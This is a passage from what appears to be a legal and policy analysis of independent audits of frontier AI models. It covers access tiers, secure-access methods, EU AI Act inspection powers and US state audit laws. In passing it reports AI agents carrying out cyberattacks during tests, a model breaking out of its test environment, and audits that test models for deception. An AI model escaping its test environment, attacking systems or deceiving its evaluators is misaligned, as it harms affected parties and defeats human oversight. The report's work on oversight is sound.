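| Access Level 2 | Log probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods and more of the system's settings | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities than earlier ones |
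| Access Level 3 | All activations and gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning, and direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Major advances, or releases that depend on the audit's result |

The week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls short of even the first level. The Hugging Face investigation fits none of the levels, because its team had raw transcripts that few evaluators see but could not prompt the main model. Charnock and colleagues allow for such mixtures, since a developer may offer one level of model access and different levels of information and time.

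A bigger difficulty is that Level 2 excludes activations, even though one hidden layer helped more than all the additional transcripts in the lie-detection experiment. An evaluator who wanted one layer would have to ask for Level 3, where the developer's security objections are strongest. A contract could avoid this by adding activations from one layer to Level 2 for audits that look for deception.

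The levels are useful mainly as a shared vocabulary. Charnock and colleagues based them on published information, expert discussions and their reading of the code, not on experiments showing that each level produces a better audit. They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for developers today.

### Technical means of secure access

The simplest way to provide deeper access is the de facto white-box API that Casper and colleagues describe. The developer can give the evaluator an account that expires automatically, limit it to the material needed for the test, and log every file opened and operation performed. More sensitive work can take place in a secure room, as in the copyright case against OpenAI, with visitors screened and escorted. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use these measures. Setting them up takes staff time, which is a burden for a developer close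 to a release.

The developer can reduce the risk that log probabilities or activations reveal the model's design by limiting the number of queries or the layers it exposes. But a limit on queries also limits the audit's data, so the developer and the auditor need to know how much data the planned test requires.

These controls protect the developer, but a developer that runs the API could still deceive the auditor by returning answers or activations from a safer model. Zero-knowledge proofs might prevent this. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that the answer came from those weights, which the auditor can check without seeing them. To show that customers use the same model, the developer would have to supply proofs for the public service as well.

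A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer could load the model into it and the evaluator could load the tests, and only the agreed results would come out. This would also stop the developer from seeing the test questions and training a later model to pass them. However, current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also expect that privacy-preserving tools will need to handle large computations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

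Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, and consider the top two technically and organisationally infeasible for now. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer.

They also suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. The Hugging Face investigation is a reason to be careful here. The investigators could go back to the transcripts when an AI reader's account seemed too generous to the attackers. An auditor who received only the summary could not check it against the original material.

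## 2024 to 2026: the EU AI Act's power to inspect models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, lets the European Commission inspect a general-purpose model even if its developer runs no platform or search engine. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which supervises these models. It can begin with written questions and go as far as having outside experts examine a model's weights.

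### From written questions to the model itself

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. An auditor would recognise much of this material, such as internal test results and descriptions of safeguards. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, but it cannot write to the developer itself. The AI Office first assesses whether a request is warranted, under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*.

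Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds, but it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The first ground is to check compliance when the answers the Office received under Article 91 are insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal warning from the scientific panel. The Office can use the second ground without first sending written questions, but only for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. On either ground, the Commission can request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

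Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and hear the developer's side before imposing the fine.

These articles do not let officials enter a data centre and copy a model, so a developer could pay the fine and keep refusing. But the European Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

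### National authorities and high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the datasets that the developer used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require it. They can see the source code only if they give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and have either exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

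Article 92 sets no such conditions on access to source code. But the national authorities have a clearer right to training data, which Article 92 does not mention. To see a frontier model's training data, the Commission would probably have to request it as "additional information" under Article 91.

The national authorities will have little to inspect until the main duties for high-risk systems apply. The EU has postponed those duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

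### Source code in trade agreements

The conditions in Article 74 resemble limits that the EU had already accepted in trade agreements. During the 2010s, governments began to add clauses that forbid a country to demand the source code of software owned by companies from the other country. They feared that officials would pass the code to local competitors. The exceptions determine whether a regulator can still inspect the software, and they vary a great deal:

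| Agreement | Who may still require source code |
|---|---|
| EU–Japan (2018) | Courts, tribunals and competition authorities that are remedying a breach of competition law |
| US–Mexico–Canada (2018) | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding |
| EU–United Kingdom (2020) | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect the public safety of users online |
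| EU–New Zealand (2023) | Regulators, courts and bodies that certify products, to check compliance with the law, including rules against discrimination and bias |

The EU's trade agreements also contain general exceptions for measures necessary for aims such as protecting health or enforcing other laws. The necessity test is demanding, because a government can lose if a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

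Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations that a clause the EU was proposing at the World Trade Organization would restrict the EU's freedom to regulate AI. In *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), she argued that regulators and courts need access to source code to find out whether software respects people's rights. The WTO negotiators left the clause out of their 2024 text after the United States withdrew its support for such rules.

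The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have given authorities the source code of a high-risk system on a reasoned request, where necessary to assess conformity. The final Act also required other methods to have failed first. An authority that can show it tried less intrusive methods can more easily defend its demand as "necessary" under a trade agreement. Trade law therefore helps to explain the wording, although lawmakers concerned only with trade secrets might have written the same conditions.

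These clauses give the largest American developers little protection from Article 92, because the EU had no agreement with the United States containing one when it adopted the Act. A British or Japanese developer has a better argument, but it would need its government to take up the dispute, because the EU–UK agreement does not create rights that companies can enforce in EU courts. It is unclear whether "source code" includes weights, since training produces them and programmers do not write them. If it does not, a clause might protect the code that runs a model but not the far more valuable weights.

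### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 left the details to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. Under Article 2 of that regulation, a decision to request access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access may include:

- APIs and internal access;
- source code and model weights;
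- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model.

The Commission may also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation expressly allows it to demand more. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, such as a slow or restricted connection.

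This would cover everything the non-profit evaluator in the invented case wants. The evaluator could record activations by inspecting the system's state, and fine-tune the model using its weights. The comparison with employees also supports the evaluator's request, because the developer already gives its own safety researchers this access and could not easily call it impractical.

The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. An evaluation of whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions may need only an API without filters, so a demand for the weights would be hard to justify. The case for seeing the model's internals is stronger when the evaluation tests for deception, as experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest.

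The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of what the evaluators do. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions or changing the model's behaviour in response. But logs also show whether someone is copying the weights. The regulation allows the Commission to have them disabled only to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

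#### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts after an open call, choose them from a standing list, or hire them through public procurement. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's previous appointments and any contract with this or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, since groups such as METR and Apollo Research have worked inside OpenAI under agreements with the company. The hypothetical evaluator would be a good candidate because its only tie to the developer is an ordinary API account.

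The developer may submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert does not meet the criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet them. It may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

#### Who sees the results

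Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it to keep what they learn confidential, and Recital 167 specifically mentions intellectual property and trade secrets. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The 2026 regulation extends these duties to the experts. It also binds them to Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which EU officials must keep professional secrets even after they leave their posts.

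Margoni and King (2026) observe in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act directs sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public receives material such as a summary of the training content. This is a drawback for independent auditors, because an expert who discovered that a model deceives its testers would report this to the Commission and could not publish the evidence independently. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires vetted researchers to publish their results.

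If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer can see the evidence against it, which may include other companies' documents. Under the regulation's confidentiality ring, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted versions, and they may not share the contents with the developer. Companies must identify their secrets, and the Commission can make them justify each claim. If they do not, it may treat the material as non-confidential. These rules do not give an auditor whose complaint started the case access to the file.

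### The industry's objections

CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, criticised the draft regulation in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), which it submitted in April. The Commission changed some of the procedure but kept the powers that CCIA disliked most.

| Subject | CCIA's position on the draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
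| Types of access | API access should be the preferred method, and model access a last resort | Still includes weights, source code, infrastructure and employee-level access |
| Logs | The Commission should not be able to disable them | It can, to the extent necessary |
| Interim measures | The Commission should lose this power or meet a stricter test | It keeps the power |
| Choice of experts | Developers should be able to object formally | They may submit reasoned observations |
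| Experts' handling of data | The draft ignored Article 78(2) and needed a duty to delete data | Article 78(2) applies to experts |
| Real-time data sharing | Developers should have a say in the method | The Commission may invite them to propose one |
| Reply to preliminary findings | 14 days is too short, and developers need at least four weeks | At least 21 days |

CCIA argued that the list of access types went beyond Article 92. This argument is weak for source code, which Article 92 explicitly mentions. CCIA's quotation from the article stops just before that mention. The argument is stronger for weights, because the Act does not mention them and an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not. A developer could ask the EU courts to annul a demand for weights on this ground. The Commission would have a good reply, which is that Article 92 provides for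 access to "the general-purpose AI model" and a model consists of its weights.

The Commission must try information requests before seeking access to a model when it is checking compliance, but not when it is investigating a systemic risk.

CCIA's objection to disabling logs is stronger. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models from theft, which may be difficult if developers cannot see who is using their systems. CCIA suggested controlled evaluation environments that keep the logs running. If the Commission or a third party held those logs, the developer could not study the tests, and investigators could still trace a leak.

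It also warned that one expert might evaluate several competing developers and carry secrets between them. The final regulation makes contracts with other developers part of the independence assessment, but it does not bar an expert from evaluating one company for the Commission in March and its rival in May.

The power to order interim measures may raise the hardest legal question. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. CCIA argues that the Act allows such orders only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The regulation gives developers no express right to be heard before such an order, and a developer would surely raise this omission in court.

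### What developers have promised outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them and try to make them fail, and a recital says they may do this through internal or independent external testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described a stricter duty in November 2026. She said the Act obliges these developers to have external experts test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

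The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains the firmer commitment. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

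Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe enough. It also does not need them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

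After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, or to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These commitments partly address the problem of terms of service that forbid safety testing.

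The hypothetical evaluator would get less access under the Code than through an appointment by the Commission, but would have more freedom to publish. The developer might satisfy the Code without giving evaluators access to the model's internals. It also chooses the evaluators and decides how many are "adequate", so it could admit others and reject this one. The evaluator could not sue over the rejection, because the Code is neither a statute nor a contract with evaluators. It could complain to the AI Office, which might conclude that the developer has not followed the Code and ask how else the developer complies with the Act.

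The Act gives companies that build AI systems on someone else's model a formal right to complain, and the 2026 regulation lets them comment before the Commission closes a case they started. An evaluator that sold a testing tool built on the developer's API might qualify. However, a complaint does not oblige the Commission to evaluate the model, and it would not give the evaluator access to the model.

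### The first months of enforcement

The Commission had little hands-on access to models before its powers took effect. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered in May 2026 to let the Commission use GPT-5.5 Cyber. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had not led to a similar offer. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it has no statutory power to demand access to a model.

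The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. That is few people to examine several developers' models in depth, which makes the power to appoint outside experts more important. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. It still prefers informal technical discussions with developers, and intends to use its formal powers when these fail.

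The first information requests followed within weeks, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so he is more likely to know when the letters arrived. The later date falls on the weekend when Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

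Some of the questions were about copyright, training data, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. So before the Commission sent any auditors of its own, it was checking whether developers had used outside ones. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which governs models, does not distinguish simple requests from others and requires the developer to supply the information.

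#### Incidents during testing

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the attacks their models had carried out during tests in the summer, and it sent more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, which is a good reason not to rely on written answers alone.

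The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on a Euronews report, reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act applies. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

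If the specialists are right, a developer could refuse to let the Commission examine a model that the developer uses only internally, however dangerous the model had proved. The Commission could still evaluate models already on sale and ask whether the developer had properly assessed the risks before releasing them.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet used Article 92 against either company, and it has not announced using it against any other developer.

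To access a model, the Commission would need a decision under Article 92, separate from any decision to open an investigation. It can adopt the Article 92 decision before or after proceedings begin. It would also need a secure environment for testing, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building these for the most advanced models. Until they are ready, the Commission could more easily justify inspecting weights on the developer's own systems than taking a copy, because Article 78 obliges it to protect whatever it receives.

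## 2025 to 2026: audit laws in the United States

Congress has not given any federal agency a power like the European Commission's to inspect general-purpose models. States were the first in the country to require frontier developers to let outsiders check them, and their laws rely on auditors the developer hires rather than experts a regulator appoints.

California, New York and Illinois all regulate models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, according to Mondaq, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

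### Disclosure laws without audits

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and how they use third parties to assess those risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this use of third parties a "self-described policy commitment" and confirms that neither law requires an audit.

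A developer could therefore write in its framework that it consults outsiders when it sees fit. But SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promised evaluators white-box access would have to provide it until it changed the framework. An evaluator could not enforce that promise itself, because only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million.

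Lawmakers in both states had considered requiring independent audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required them annually from 2026. The RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, contained a similar requirement, but legislators removed it before passing the bill that June.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it unanimously and OpenAI endorsed it. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to start.

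Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because traditional auditors may lack that expertise, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the required independence.

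#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers the developer's duties under Section 10 of the Act, which include publishing and following a safety framework, reporting on new models before releasing them, and regularly giving the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. The developer writes the framework, so it largely sets the benchmark for its own audit, as online platforms do under the Digital Services Act.

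The Act prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Checking compliance with this duty could require more access than checking the others. If a developer announced that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor would struggle to confirm this without running tests or at least studying the developer's own tests. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor might check only what the developer knew at the time, without examining the model.

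#### What the developer must hand over

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not define "materials", and a developer could argue that the word means only documents. The access clause gives only documents as an example, and it does not use the term "model weight", which the Act defines.

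The auditor could reply that the example is expressly not exhaustive. The Act also lets developers restrict copying and require review on their premises, which would make as much sense for weights as for documents. Internal test results and deployment logs should qualify on either reading if the audit needs them. Access to activations is less certain, and fine-tuning access would be hardest to claim because it involves changing the model, not just inspecting it.

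The developer can impose security protocols without an authority's approval to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These may include confidentiality requirements and limits on taking notes or removing materials. The clause concerns how the auditor handles the materials and does not expressly allow the developer to withhold them. A strict protocol could still undermine an audit, because an auditor who could not take notes would find it very hard to analyse as many transcripts as the Hugging Face investigators received.

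#### Redactions and enforcement

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer can still make the permitted redactions if officials ask for access to the report. The auditor may therefore see evidence that the officials enforcing the Act do not. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act does not explain how.

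Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, far below the EU AI Act's limit on fines for refusing access.

The Act penalises a developer that fails to have the required audit performed, but does not list withholding materials from the auditor as a separate violation. To penalise a refusal, the attorney general would need to argue that an audit without the necessary materials does not count as the required audit. The auditor has no right to sue, but it can resign or record the refusal in its report, which must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed.

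### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register with California's Government Operations Agency. This means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. A non-profit that tests a model for hidden dangers out of scientific interest probably does not need to register, and registration would not give it access.

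CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the registration law's independence rules. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although it may accept a reasonable fee;
- evaluate its own work, such as safety controls it designed for the company;
- let the people conducting the audit seek or accept a job with the company during the audit;
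- assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the audited subject as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends, which could make an auditor reluctant to upset a future employer.

The most useful provision for access requires the auditor's report to identify "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available" to the auditor. This makes gaps harder to hide, though it does not force a developer to fill them. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's reporting standards instead.

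The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must develop criteria covering IVOs' competence, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

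Developers have a legal incentive to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts offered much stronger protection. At first, certification would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. A later draft would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final wording weakens the incentive to seek an audit, but it also gives developers less reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

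### The expert group and embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing these laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to May 2027 and moved the opening of the auditor registry to the same year, according to Mondaq. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether IVOs could work on site at frontier developers and independently verify their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

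*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The Government Operations Agency consulted all four advisers and the state's emergency services office in writing the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

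The main proposal on audits, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the state would set baseline standards and developers would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would need a licence, receive sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. This would fix the problem in Illinois, where the developer can redact the report before officials read it.

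Neither the governor's list of proposals nor CalMatters' account of the report mentions evaluators based inside the companies. Continuous testing might still put them there, since evaluators would need access to unfinished versions of a model during training, and developers rarely let those leave their systems. But evaluators could also test these versions remotely through an API. A statute would have to specify where evaluators work and what they can see, because "sufficient access" could mean anything from an API to the weights.

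The group also recommended that California consider assigning auditors to companies itself, instead of letting companies hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could revoke the licences of auditors who lacked independence or technical expertise. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they will be invited back. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to fear losing work by asking a developer for too much.

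None of these proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. He has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, which are separate from the audit proposals. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse any particular access rule.

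| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be an audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, throughout development and deployment |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The state might assign auditors, who would still charge companies fees |
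| What must the auditor receive? | Whatever the developer promises in its framework | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the contract provides | Sufficient access to the models |
| What happens to trade secrets? | The developer may redact them from published documents | The developer may redact them from the published report and the state's copy | IVOs may redact them from their annual reports to the state | Regulators would receive unredacted findings |
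| Who can enforce access? | The attorney general, if the developer breaks a promise in its framework | The attorney general, indirectly | Nobody, apart from the parties to the contract | Future legislation would have to decide |

The same week as the report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks carried out by its agents. A lawsuit can also compel access, because each side can demand relevant documents and electronic records from the other. A court can let expert witnesses examine confidential material under a protective order. This access covers only what the claims require, and evaluators who aren't working on the case don't get it.

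### Federal promises and information powers

Federal policy relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary, and its pledge on outside auditors is so general that a company could fulfill it by hiring a firm to read its policies.

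OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to admit embedded evaluators, but access depends on individual agreements, so an evaluator they turn away has no contract to enforce.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could give such promises some legal force under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer told customers that independent auditors had full access to its models when they did not, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A vague promise to work with an auditor would be much harder to prove false.

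The FTC itself can also demand information. Section 6(b) of the same Act lets it order companies to answer written questions and file special reports, even if it does not suspect a violation. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. In an investigation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents and physical objects, answer questions in writing or give testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

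The FTC could use these powers to obtain access to internal test results, logs and staff, all of which independent auditors usually request. The powers are less suited to testing a model, because Congress wrote them for collecting evidence. The FTC Act also generally forbids the agency to publish trade secrets it obtains this way. An outside evaluator could alert the FTC to a misleading safety claim but could not demand to see the evidence.

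### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) objected that the order threatened state laws protecting the public, including those on frontier models.

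An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The podcast host Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, writes that pre-emption requires an act of Congress and is very unlikely before the new Congress meets in January 2027. He supports California's plan and relies partly on what he has heard in Washington, so his forecast deserves some caution. A federal agency can also pre-empt state law if Congress has given it the authority, but the Federal Communications Commission would struggle to show that its powers over telephone, broadcasting and similar services extend to safety reports on AI models.

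Wiblin thinks a court challenge is the bigger risk. A developer could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or takes the developer's trade secrets without compensation. Illinois's audit requirement should be easier to defend against the trade secrets argument than a duty to publish would be, because the auditor sees the secrets in confidence and the developer can redact the report.

The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The White House Accord would not qualify because it is not legally binding. A federal statute with substantially weaker audit requirements would not qualify either, so developers would still have to follow the Illinois Act unless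 Congress expressly pre-empted it.

### Whether a duty to be audited gives a right of access

A law can require an audit without giving the auditor everything a good audit needs. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit but leaves access largely unspecified. Illinois avoids that mistake by including an access clause, but the clause covers only what the audit reasonably requires, and the developer chooses who plans the audit.

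Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for deception before release. One firm offers to check that the tests took place and that a senior manager approved the results. A second firm wants to repeat the tests and examine the model's activations. The developer can comply with the access clause by hiring the first firm and giving it every document it requests. The second firm cannot demand access to the model, because the clause gives that right only to the auditor the developer has retained.

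Supporters of audit laws can reply that professional standards stop an auditor from asking for too little evidence. Under the standards American accountants use for such work, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A developer would also not want to publish a report in which the auditor declined to reach a conclusion.

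The FTC's experience with Facebook supports this reply but also shows how long the remedy can take. A 2012 settlement required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that time that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 the FTC imposed a stricter order. The assessor now had to gather facts and run tests itself, could not rely primarily on management's assertions, and needed the FTC's approval.

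Liability could have a similar effect. An auditor in California who conceals a gap in access risks removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. If a developer relies on a superficial audit in court, the plaintiff may use the same audit to show how little the developer wanted to know. But people harmed by a model would struggle to sue the auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, with narrow exceptions for people the auditor intended to rely on its report. The Illinois Act does not create a right to sue either.

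Standards and liability can make an auditor collect enough evidence to answer the question it has agreed to, but they do not make it choose a harder question. In the example, the first firm may have excellent evidence that the developer followed its framework and still know nothing about whether the deception tests work. Illinois could reduce this problem by interpreting "best practices" to require technical tests of important safety claims, although the Act does not expressly authorize any agency to write such a standard. California's proposals address the problem more directly, because the state would set the standards and might also choose the auditor.

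## Whether safety audits of frontier models meet the conditions

Illinois will give access to auditors hired by the developer, and the EU AI Act gives it to experts appointed by the Commission. The non-profit evaluator in the hypothetical case belongs to neither group. Unless the Digital Services Act covers the developer's chatbot, the evaluator would need a new law to record the model's activations or fine-tune the model without the developer's consent.

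Both sides would probably base their arguments about such a law on the Commission's 2020 rule. That rule allows compulsory access only where a specific sector has a market failure that competition law cannot solve, and the access must respect the data holder's legitimate interests and existing law.

### A sector that supplies every other industry

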